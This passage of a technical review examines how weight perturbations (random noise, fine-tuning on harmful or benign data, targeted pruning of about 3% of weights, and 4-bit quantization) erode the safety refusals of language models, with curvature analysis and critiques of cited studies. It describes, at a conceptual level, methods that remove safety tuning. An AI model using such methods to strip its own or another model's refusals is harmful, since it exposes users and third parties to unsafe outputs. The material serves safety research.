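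*Fisher Width* (2026) summarizes this with an effective Fisher dimension, Tr(F) divided by the largest curvature. This is the number of directions, all as steep as the steepest one, that would produce the same trace. It is 1,000 in the first row and d in the last. A random step must be √(d/effective dimension) times as long as a step in the worst direction to do the same damage. This ratio does depend on the number of weights, which is why random and directed changes look so different when researchers compare them by length.

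The number of steep directions also determines how much the damage varies between random perturbations. If k equally steep directions account for the damage, its standard deviation is √(2/k) of its mean, which is 4.5% for 1,000 directions and 141% for one. Chen and colleagues report nearly identical results along different random directions, which suggests that many steep directions contribute to the damage, even if they are a tiny fraction of all directions.

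### Is curvature in language models concentrated?

For a model with a billion weights, F would have 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Researchers can instead estimate the spectrum of such a matrix, the distribution of its eigenvalues, by multiplying the matrix by test vectors, which requires only gradients. Most study the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The Hessian resembles F in a well-trained model, but it can have negative eigenvalues, which mark directions where the loss curves downward.

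*Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Hessian eigenvalues of well-trained networks, including language models, follow a power law, with a few large and a great many near zero. The j-th largest curvature is then proportional to j⁻ˢ, and a larger exponent s gives more protection against random perturbations. With a billion weights, the effective dimension would be about 1.6 for s = 2, 21 for s = 1 and 63,000 for s = 0.5. This protection doesn't require a sharp boundary between steep and flat directions, but it weakens when curvature decays slowly, because the small curvatures of the many flatter directions add up.

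Curvature is harder to measure in larger models. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) found isolated large eigenvalues in Pythia-160M, an openly documented language model. These outliers were clear only when the step size for estimating second derivatives was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 or 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The spectrum of Pythia-1.4B was fairly consistent between 0.0001 and 0.001. They also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and found very large negative eigenvalues. That estimate used only ten iterations, which is enough to locate extreme eigenvalues but not to count the flat directions reliably.

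These studies used ordinary text, but Springer and colleagues looked at safety directly, computing gradients on 100 safe replies from the BeaverTails safety dataset. For each weight matrix, they compressed the gradients to 4,096 numbers by random projection. The eigenvalues fell off steeply in every type of matrix. Part of that drop comes from the method, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. At least 3,996 of the 4,096 would be zero for any model, so only the decay within the first 100 is informative.

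Handling each matrix separately also ignores curvature that links different parts of the network. Granziol and Juarev tested a similar shortcut that treats each layer's Hessian separately. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, the average relative error was 94%. For a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion, it was 121%, and the approximate and true results were almost perpendicular on average. Errors that large would make the shortcut unreliable for finding the most dangerous directions. They don't affect the expected damage from isotropic noise, because that depends on the trace, which uses only diagonal entries, and the shortcut keeps those.

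*FishBack* (2026) reports a related measurement for activations, not weights. It gives the complete Fisher spectrum for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The effective rank, an entropy-based count of the directions that matter, ranged from 2.4% of the dimensions at layer 3 to 17% at layer 11. For models with 8 billion weights it was near 0.1%, but only 50 directions were retained for that figure, which limited how large it could be.

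Together, the measurements support the view that a few directions are steep and the many others are nearly flat. They don't yet establish how flat those other directions are on harmful requests, and the damage done by noise depends heavily on that.

Some directions are exactly flat. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give the example of a digit classifier in which certain pixels are always blank, so changing the weights attached to them does not affect the output. A random direction is never that flat, because it has a small component along every steep direction. They estimated the volume of the region around a network in which its outputs stay nearly the same. Sampling directions uniformly gave volumes that were, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small, so they sampled flatter directions more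 often. Random noise is therefore far from the safest way to perturb a model, and enough of it causes damage as the small steep components add up.

### Why the basin has a flat floor and a sharp edge

Under a quadratic model, doubling the noise quadruples the damage at every scale, so there is no flat region followed by a sudden change. Peng and colleagues, however, found that refusals held steady as the perturbation grew and then failed over a short distance.

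Thresholds can reconcile the two, since a refusal holds until noise reduces its margin to zero. The table follows one refusal in a model that always picks the likelier option. The margin starts at 7, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying.

| Fall in log-odds | Probability of refusing | KL divergence | Quadratic estimate | Choice |
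|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.004 | 0.002 | Refuse |
| 4 | 95.3% | 0.044 | 0.007 | Refuse |
| 6 | 73.1% | 0.307 | 0.016 | Refuse |
| 8 | 26.9% | 1.305 | 0.029 | Comply |

The choice switches abruptly, although the probability changes continuously. The KL divergence rises much faster than the quadratic estimate, reaching about 31 times that estimate when the log-odds reach zero. With respect to the log-odds, the curvature of a two-way choice is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusing. This is close to zero for a confident refusal, which is why such a refusal is flat, and it grows to its maximum as the odds become even. Chen and colleagues derive a related result for scores averaged over noise: the closer the average is to perfect, the more slowly it can change as the weights move.

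The quadratic has the same value for ε and −ε because it measures how much the outputs change, not whether they become safer. Margins can differ between the two, which is how LLaMA2-7B-chat could comply on one side of its original weights and refuse on the other. If margins were the whole explanation, the ASR averaged over random directions would level off at 50% for requests that the model originally refused. The gibberish farther out on both sides would have to come from something else, damage to the network as a whole.

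### Do perturbed models keep the meaning of their answers?

Chen and colleagues accept that thresholds contribute to the basin's shape but think it also reflects a deeper stability of meaning. If noise were too weak to change which token ranks first, a perturbed model would repeat the original reply word for word. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a strategy to hack a government database, then gave the same request to nine noisy copies, always taking the top-ranked token. All nine copies refused, though their wording differed from the original reply and one offered advice on cybersecurity instead.

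This rules out the idea that no token changes inside the basin. It is still compatible with thresholds if the decision to refuse has a wide margin and the choice of words has a narrow one. The printed replies support that reading, since all of them, including the original, begin "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with" and differ only afterwards. Refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens, which the noise did not change.

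The evidence is also thin. Nine passes out of nine show, with 99% confidence, only that at least 60% of noise draws would preserve this refusal. The stated noise scale is again σ = 0.01, which is doubtful for the reasons given earlier. It may be a decimal error, since the paper gives the noise scale behind one of its guarantees as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. If the stated scale is ten times too large here, the replies came from models at σ = 0.001, where the safety score was still perfect.

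The threshold account also fits the smooth change in likelihoods described earlier. It fits Chen and colleagues' observation that basins tend to be wider for easier tests, such as MMLU, than for harder ones, such as the graduate-level science test GPQA. They suggest that training reaches flatter regions on easy tasks, but larger margins on easy questions would produce the same pattern.

Recording the log-odds of refusal as the noise grows would be a more decisive test. If thresholds explain the flat floor, the log-odds should fall steadily inside the basin even while the replies remain refusals. If the network actively preserves the meaning of its answers, the log-odds should stay nearly level until the edge. Thresholds are the better-supported explanation for now, though they don't fully explain the edge.

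### Where the quadratic stops working

Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights and measured its average loss on web text as they added noise. The loss rose sharply beyond a certain noise level, even though this measure has no scoring threshold. The quadratic estimate below matches the measured rise at σ = 0.01.

| σ | Measured rise in loss | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|
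| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.030 | 3.03 | 0.72 |

The loss grows quadratically up to about σ = 0.01, as the theory predicts. Setting σ²Tr/2 equal to the loss increase of 0.08 at σ = 0.01 gives a Hessian trace of about 1,600, or an average curvature of roughly 0.00001 per direction. The quadratic predicts only half the actual increase at σ = 0.02 and a quarter of it at σ = 0.03. The sharp edge therefore comes from both the thresholds in the scores and the faster-than-quadratic growth of the loss.

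Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the next term. For noise of relative size ρ in one component of a network, the average KL divergence is

ρ²A + ρ⁴B + …

where A is half the trace of the component's Fisher matrix, measured in units of typical weight size, and B summarizes the fourth-order terms. The odd powers vanish from the average because every draw of noise is as likely as its opposite. The quadratic is reliable while ρ is well below √(A/|B|), a limit that depends on the model, the component and the task. Ji and colleagues tested their framework on Pythia-1B with a bracket-matching task, so their measurements don't give the limit for refusals.

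The higher-order terms also describe how damage in different components interacts. At the quadratic level, the interaction between independent noise in two components averages to zero, so the damage from each adds. With larger noise, a change in one component alters how the network responds to a change in another, and the sum no longer estimates the total damage well.

The noise in the worked example is well past this limit. If a typical weight is 0.02, a model with a billion weights has a weight vector about 630 long, so noise of length 1,000 would have a ρ of about 1.6. Real models lose nearly all of their behavior at a ρ between 0.2 and 0.5. The example correctly compares small steps in different directions, but it can't be used to predict how much noise a language model will tolerate.

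F changes as the weights move, so a direction that is flat at the original weights can become steep farther away. Random noise isn't biased toward such directions, but Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can steer the weights toward them.

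## Why do some small, non-random weight changes remove safety tuning?

A model's refusals change sharply along only a few directions in its weights. Random noise mostly misses these directions, but training can move the weights straight along them because it follows the gradient of the loss on its data. Even a small training update can therefore remove safety tuning. It is less clear why training on harmless data sometimes moves the weights in the same way, and whether these directions affect safety in particular or everything the model has learned.

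### The worst direction

Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. They adjusted a direction δ step by step to solve

maximize L(θ + αδ), subject to ‖δ‖² = d

where L is a benchmark score, flipped so that higher is worse. The constraint gives δ the length of a typical Gaussian vector, so α is directly comparable to the noise scale σ.

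These models keep their refusals along random directions until the noise is fairly large. Every ability had already collapsed in all three models at the smallest step tested along the directions that the search found, so the true edge there could be much closer to the original weights than that step. Under the quadratic model, if 1,000 directions were equally steep and the rest flat, as in the earlier worked example, a step of about 0.1 along one steep direction would do as much damage to a 7-billion-weight model as random noise of length 251, the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's basin.

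Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that holds in every direction, but it covers only tiny changes. It applies to a smoothed model, which adds fresh noise of scale σ to its weights before replying. If the smoothed model passes a share p of safety tests, then after any weight change of length D it still passes at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed share falls to 50% when D reaches 0.004.

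### Where fine-tuning falls

Fine-tuning directions fall between random directions and the worst direction in how much they damage safety. Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B toward each of three fine-tuned versions, scaling the changes to the size of random noise. Safety held about as far in the direction of Alibaba's own long-context version as it does in a random direction. The basins were narrower and had steeper sides in the direction of a version trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. In the direction of a version trained briefly on harmful examples, refusals collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

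Weight changes can also selectively damage safety when the training data contain no harmful requests. In earlier work on "emergent misalignment", training a model to write code with hidden security flaws led it to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues computed gradients from that insecure code and from a secure version of the same tasks. The safety basin was much narrower along the insecure direction than along the secure one, but MMLU scores were equally stable along both.

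The actual distances are short:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B's weights | Length |
|---|---|
| Random noise at the edge of the basin | 251 |
| To the long-context version | 152 |
| To the base model, before any chat or safety tuning | 26 |
| Alpaca training, higher learning rate | 3.1 |
| Alpaca training, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Brief training on harmful examples | 0.07 |

A radius measured with random noise can't show that a fine-tuned model is safe. Chen and colleagues infer that ordinary fine-tuning stays inside the basin and so preserves earlier abilities. But the base model, which has had no safety tuning, is also inside by this measure, at about a tenth of the radius. The training that turned it into a chat model moved the weights by only 26. A random perturbation of length 251 leaves the safety tuning in place because it typically moves the model only about 0.003 along the line between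 the base and chat models.

A small, directed update may also be enough to remove safety tuning because the tuning itself seems to change the weights very little. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* examines three tuning methods on synthetic data and finds that they change a model's MLP weights only minimally.

### Removing a chosen 3% of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, deleted weights instead of shifting them. They estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models contributes to refusals and to ordinary instruction-following, then set to zero the weights that matter for refusals but not for instruction-following, about 3% of the total. This raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tasks changed little, so a general breakdown can't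 explain the result. Springer and colleagues note that removing a random 3% of weights, by contrast, has a negligible effect.

The random result is consistent with the safety basin. A random 3% of the weights carries about 3% of their squared length, so deleting it is a perturbation with ρ = √0.03, or 0.17. Chen and colleagues found that safety was still preserved at a similar ρ of about 0.15. If the chosen weights are of typical size, deleting them moves the model equally far, so the difference in outcome comes only from the direction of the change.

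In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is still 210 million weights, and zeroing them all is one particular step in a space of 210 million dimensions. The experiment shows that this step badly damages safety, but it doesn't show that safety depends on only a few directions.

Wei and colleagues also froze the safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the others, but freezing helped only against minor modifications. They suggest that fine-tuning can create new pathways around the original safety mechanism. The *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* treats safety tuning as teaching a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and proposes that a few essential components can provide the guardrails. The freezing result complicates this view because protecting those components may not preserve refusals, even if they are enough to produce them.

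### Is the safety basin narrow?

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the safety basin is narrow in harmful directions. They define the alignment direction as the weights of a safety-tuned model minus those of its untuned counterpart, and the harmful direction as the weight change produced by fine-tuning on harmful data. They then measure how far the weights can move in each direction before the model becomes unsafe.

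| Model | Tolerance, alignment direction | Tolerance, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The measure records the farthest safe point on either side of the original model, so it doesn't show how far a model can move backward along the alignment direction, toward its untuned counterpart. Still, the small tolerances in the harmful direction are consistent with Chen and colleagues' results.

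Yang and colleagues go further and claim that any departure from the alignment direction risks a sharp loss of safety. As evidence, they report that the cosine between the harmful direction and the alignment direction averages 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 8.5 × 10⁻³ for random directions. They interpret the smaller value as a sign that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction.

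The reported cosine for random directions, about 0.0085, can't be right for the model as a whole. Random directions in a model with d weights have a typical cosine of 1/√d, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for 7 billion weights, so the reported value is about 700 times too large. It also varies too little, staying between 8.48 and 8.49 × 10⁻³ across six comparisons, when cosines between independent random directions should scatter around zero. A value near 0.0085 would be normal for vectors of about ten thousand entries, so the number may be an average over small pieces of the network.

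If the cosine between harmful updates and the alignment direction does describe the whole model, it is about 50 times larger than chance. Harmful updates would then overlap with that direction more than random updates do, which is the opposite of what Yang and colleagues conclude. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* avoids whole-model cosines because they are near zero in models this large.

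The claim about perpendicular directions also conflicts with the safety basin. Nearly all the random directions that leave refusals intact are perpendicular to the alignment direction, so most perpendicular directions aren't harmful, even if the harmful ones may be perpendicular too.

Yang and colleagues' training method adds a penalty on movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. In news-classification training with up to 20% harmful data, it cut the average share of unsafe replies from 21.5% to 4.1% without lowering accuracy. This result doesn't necessarily support their geometric explanation. When the cosine between an update and the alignment direction is 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, all but 0.00004% of the update's squared length is perpendicular to that direction. If the method projects onto a single vector, as its definition implies, the penalty is almost identical to one on total distance.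 That would also explain why penalizing movement along the alignment direction had no effect, since there was almost no such movement to penalize.

### How a harmless start can bend toward danger

Fine-tuning on harmful data can be expected to follow a harmful direction. Harmless data are harder to explain, since a gradient for solving arithmetic problems has no obvious reason to point toward the loss of refusals. Springer and colleagues propose that the path starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then curves into them. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts, written here with g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, H for that loss's Hessian and P for projection onto the k steepest directions of the refusal loss:

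1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Each of the k directions has curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures of all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The fine-tuning gradient barely touches the sensitive directions at the start, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The gradient turns toward the sensitive directions as the weights move, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, where F is the Fisher matrix for refusals and γ is the strength of the coupling.

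The argument treats training as a smooth flow in which the weights always move straight down the gradient. After a short time t, they have moved by

Δθ = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + …

The first term, the initial velocity, has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second, the acceleration, does. Substituting the acceleration term into the quadratic loss ½ΔθᵀFΔθ gives a rise of at least about γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues write the law as λγ²t⁴. The extra λ is correct if γ measures plain acceleration, but their formal definition of γ already includes the steepness through F^½.

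A two-weight example shows how fine-tuning can remove safety tuning. Weight x improves a new task and weight y controls refusals. The fine-tuning loss is −x + cxy, and the refusal loss is λy²/2. At x = y = 0, the fine-tuning loss slopes only along x, so training first raises x and leaves y unchanged. As x grows to t, the slope along y grows to ct, so training pushes y down to about −ct²/2 and the refusal loss rises to about λc²t⁴/8. This can happen even if no training example mentions refusals, as long as the best value of y for the new task depends on x.

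The law implies much faster growth than random movement does:

| How the weights move | Distance in sensitive directions | Refusal loss | Effect of doubling the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random steps | grows as √t | grows as t | 2 times the loss |
| Straight line with some initial overlap | grows as t | grows as t² | 4 times |
| Curved path with no initial overlap | grows as t² | grows as t⁴ | 16 times |

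Fourth-power growth is slow at first, which could explain why some models seem stable for several steps and then fail abruptly. But a refusal with a large margin would also fail abruptly if each step reduced that margin by the same amount, so we can't identify fourth-power growth as the cause from abrupt failure alone.

### What the law assumes

Springer and colleagues prove that safety must degrade if the condition holds, but they don't show how often it holds. Curvature coupling is the least secure part, because the theory depends on the acceleration Hg systematically pointing toward the sensitive directions. If Hg pointed in a random direction, it would miss them for the same reason that noise does.

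The orthogonality must also be nearly exact. Any initial overlap adds a drift of up to εt, which exceeds the curved drift of γt²/2 until t reaches 2ε/γ. The fourth-power law therefore applies only after that point and while higher-order terms remain small. Low-rank sensitivity is also a strong assumption, because the small curvatures of the nearly flat directions can add up.

Two further assumptions simplify the mathematics. One is the perfect match to ideal replies mentioned earlier, although Springer and colleagues say weaker local conditions are enough. The other is that training is a smooth flow, which leaves out the finite steps and random batches of real training.

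### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. They trained either all the weights or a LoRA, a small add-on that adjusts each weight matrix. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' replies to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
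| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 arithmetic problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in all but two cases in Springer and colleagues' table, although they conclude that it always did. The exceptions were LLaMA trained with LoRA on summaries and on arithmetic. Training on the same 100 arithmetic problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.63, so the danger of a dataset depends heavily on the model.

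To test the geometry, they computed an overlap score for each update, ΔθᵀFΔθ, using compressed versions of the weights. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated the damaging datasets from the benign ones. One exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that looked harmless by this score but raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness.

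These results support the quadratic picture more than the curved path. The score uses the final change in the weights and the Fisher matrix at the starting point, so it would work equally well if the path had led straight into the sensitive directions from the start. It also isn't divided by the length of the update, so some of its success could reflect how far each dataset moved the model. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the coupling γ, which they consider too computationally demanding, or track the refusal loss over time to see whether it grew as t⁴, so the law is still a prediction.

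### A pull toward pretrained behavior

Training on harmless data might also move the weights in the sensitive directions from the start. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* builds on an earlier proposal that safety-tuned models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back toward their pretrained behavior because pretraining uses far more data than safety tuning.

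The study trained models on different fifths of Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% after a random selection, and to 5.8% after examples with mid-sized gradients. The large-gradient examples also narrowed its safety basin most and left its output probabilities closest to those of the pretrained model. Many of these examples were short-answer tasks, which don't suit a chat model's wordy style. Limiting the size of each gradient didn't solve the problem, which suggests that direction matters as well as size.

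The evidence that gradients point back toward the pretrained weights is weaker. The study compared gradients with the direction back to the pretrained weights, using only the 1,000 weights that safety and chat tuning had changed most in each part of the network. In one part of Qwen2.5-7B's last layer, the average cosine was 0.119 for large-gradient examples and 0.104 for medium-gradient ones. Middle layers showed no difference. The output probabilities do seem to move back toward those of the pretrained model, but these small differences in angle don't establish how that happens.

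Fine-tuning may also leave more of the safety tuning in place than a high attack success rate suggests. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content. It concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviors to less influential regions of weight space rather than erasing them.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

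Some defenses depend on separating safety from other skills. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one called SafeLoRA, which treats the weight difference between a safety-tuned model and its untuned counterpart as a safety subspace. SafeLoRA projects fine-tuning updates onto that subspace when they deviate too far from it.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such a subspace is specific to safety. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful examples and kept only the part of each update in those directions. Useful and harmful updates had the same share of their squared length in these directions. Restricting updates to these directions, rather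 than to random ones, made the mathematical updates more useful and the harmful updates more harmful.

Mixed training data gave a similar result. Training Qwen2.5-3B on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples raised its score on arithmetic problems from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the part of the update in the top half of the alignment directions gave 65% and 1.69, while keeping the part in a random half gave 64% and 1.57. When Ponkshe and colleagues instead removed the alignment directions from such updates, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together.

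They also compared the updates directly and found the strongest overlap between useful and harmful updates. In models tuned only for safety, useful updates overlapped with the safety update more than harmful ones did. These results are evidence against a separate safety subspace, because alignment and harmful training push refusals in opposite ways and should both use such a subspace if it existed.

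Small weight changes in a few directions could still sharply change refusals, but these findings are evidence against those directions affecting only refusals that sharply. Wei and colleagues did find weights that matter mainly for safety, but they selected individual weights for that property, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues tested the broad directions in which training had moved whole matrices. A small safety-specific component could exist without dominating any of those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping activations doesn't rule out a single refusal direction either, because one direction among thousands would hardly change the overlap.

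If Ponkshe and colleagues are right, initial orthogonality is the doubtful part of Springer and colleagues' theory. Useful training would overlap with the sensitive directions from the first step, so the damage would initially grow as t², even without a curved path.

### How much damage comes from the optimizer?

Some of the harm attributed to benign data comes from the training settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and got an ASR of 15.96%, measured by phrase search. Changing the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches averaged into each update reduced it to 4.62%, with similar MT-Bench scores. They trained the slower runs for more passes through the data, so the improvement didn't come simply from learning less.

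Averaging the weights over the course of training brought the ASR down to about 3%. At each step, the method keeps a running average

θ_avg ← ηθ_avg + (1 − η)θ_t

where θ_t is the current model and η, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average moves. The average stays closer to the original model and smooths out abrupt changes.

Some small weight changes may remove safety tuning because they have a component in a sensitive direction, which gentler training would make smaller. Distance alone is unlikely to be the reason. Kim and colleagues suggest that large learning rates and small batches push a model out of its safety basin, but in Chen and colleagues' measurements, Alpaca training kept Qwen2.5-7B's weights far inside the basin at both learning rates.

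The choice of data still matters. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca gave an ASR of 18.46%, while using 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, gave 0% and a higher MT-Bench score than Dolly. With 50,000 ORCA examples, the ASR was 0.19%. Kim and colleagues checked whether ORCA resembled safety data more closely, but the similarity was too slight to be a likely explanation for the low ASR.

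These results are hard to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' view that degradation is intrinsic to fine-tuning. Step size also has no separate effect in their smooth-flow model, where the outcome depends only on the total training time t, roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If Kim and colleagues' gentler runs had a similar t, some of the damage must come from the large, noisy steps that the model omits.

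## Does quantization affect safety the way random noise does?

Quantization affects safety only partly the way random noise does. Like noise, 4-bit rounding mostly changes refusals that were already weak, and changes toward refusing often cancel out changes toward complying. But everyone who downloads a quantized model gets the same rounding error, so any shift it causes toward refusing or complying doesn't average out across users. Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that almost every widely used language model runs in quantized form, while developers usually evaluate the full-precision version.

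### How rounding produces an error

A common 4-bit method splits each weight matrix into groups of 64 weights. It finds the lowest and highest weights in each group, divides the range between them into 15 equal steps, and moves each weight to the nearest of the 16 resulting levels. Suppose the weights in a group have a typical size of 0.02 and run from −0.047 to 0.047. Each step is then about 0.0063. A weight of 0.0100 is closest to the level at 0.0094, so its rounding error is −0.0006.

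The rounding error cannot exceed half a step, which here is 0.0031. If weights are spread evenly between levels, the typical error is the step divided by √12, or 0.0018. That is 9% of the typical weight, which matches the median relative size ρ that Kaya measured. Gaussian noise of the same typical size has no upper limit, and about 8% of its draws would exceed the largest possible rounding error.

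The error also depends on the values of the weights, unlike Gaussian noise. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) used a similar method whose levels include zero, and 16% of the 4-bit weights became exactly zero. A single large weight also affects how the other weights in its group are rounded. If one weight in the example group were 0.2, the steps would widen to 0.0165 and the other 63 weights would be rounded much more coarsely.

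Quantization step sizes scale with the spread of a layer's weights, so layers with larger weights receive larger rounding errors. Rounding is therefore closer to Peng and colleagues' layer-scaled noise than to isotropic noise. The match isn't exact, because outliers vary between layers and some formats store certain layers at higher precision. Liu and colleagues measure each layer's sensitivity to rounding separately from its sensitivity to noise.

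Quantizing to fewer bits leaves wider steps between the values a weight can take, so rounding errors are larger. The signal-to-noise ratios in *Bits or permutations?* imply a ρ of about 0.006 at 8 bits, 0.11 at 4 bits and 0.26 at 3 bits. Random noise as large as the 3-bit error destroys much of a model's behavior.

Some methods rotate the weights before rounding, which spreads the error evenly over all directions. *Q-WAM* (2026) measured this error in a model that generates robot actions. The directions that most affect those actions contained 3.1% of the error's squared length, as chance would predict, but that part caused 97% of the damage. Rounding error can therefore behave like isotropic noise and still do nearly all its harm through a few sensitive directions.

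### Comparing real errors with matched noise

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B to see whether changes in refusal come from the specific rounding error or would follow any perturbation of that size. In a forced-start test, each model received 562 harmful requests and had to continue a reply whose first eight tokens already complied. In a free-start test, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply. A judge model labeled one reply per prompt from each version of each model. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of compliant replies after 4-bit rounding.

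| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant. Kaya also labeled 800 forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which build produced them. By these labels, Qwen2.5-3B's increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B complied less, but it also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it didn't get better at recognizing harm.

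Kaya then altered the rounding error E in the two cases that had shifted. The mirror image, W − E, reverses the sign of every error. Shuffled copies rearrange the errors within each group, Gaussian copies replace each row's errors with Gaussian noise of the same length, and scaled copies halve or double E.

| Perturbation | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
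| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random copies shift by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, so neither model moves in the same direction under every disturbance of this size. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift, although neither reversed version differed significantly from the original model on its own. Scaling the error changed compliance almost in proportion. Kaya concludes that the pattern and sign of the error determine which way behavior moves, and its size determines how far.

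A first-order approximation gives the same result. If m is a refusal's margin, g is the gradient of that margin with respect to the weights, and E is the rounding error, the margin after rounding is about m + gᵀE. Reversing the sign of E reverses the shift gᵀE, and halving E halves it. For random noise, the shift averages to zero over many draws, but a shipped model contains only one draw.

### Is rounding worse than a typical random draw?

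Each random perturbation also has its own direction, and some changed refusals substantially. One Gaussian copy made Llama-3.2-3B 6.5 points more compliant, and one shuffled copy made it 7.3 points less compliant. The six random results for Llama-3.2-3B have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, so the real build is 1.8 standard deviations from their mean. For Qwen2.5-3B, the distance is 2.8 standard deviations.

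The real build moved further than all six random copies in both cases. If rounding were just another random draw, it would still produce the largest shift of the seven about 14% of the time in each case. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where the real build had already shifted, which favors extreme results. The confidence intervals for the difference between real and random errors cover uncertainty about the prompts, but not about which random perturbations Kaya drew. The experiment therefore shows that the direction of the shift depends on the particular error, but not that rounding usually moves refusals further than noise of the same size.

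Llama-3.2-3B's shuffled copies shift by an average of −4.8 points, about half the real shift, while its Gaussian copies average +2.5. The two may differ because shuffling preserves the average error in each group. If a group's inputs tend to have the same sign, a nonzero average error would push its output in the same direction before and after shuffling. Three draws of each kind are too few to tell whether this happened.

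Other 4-bit methods had mixed effects. AWQ, which rescales parts of the network to protect important weights, raised Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start compliance by 4.8 points but left Llama-3.2-3B's almost unchanged. Q4_K_M, a format for the local-inference program llama.cpp, had no significant effect on either model. MXFP4 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 16.0 points, even though its error was almost perpendicular to the default method's.

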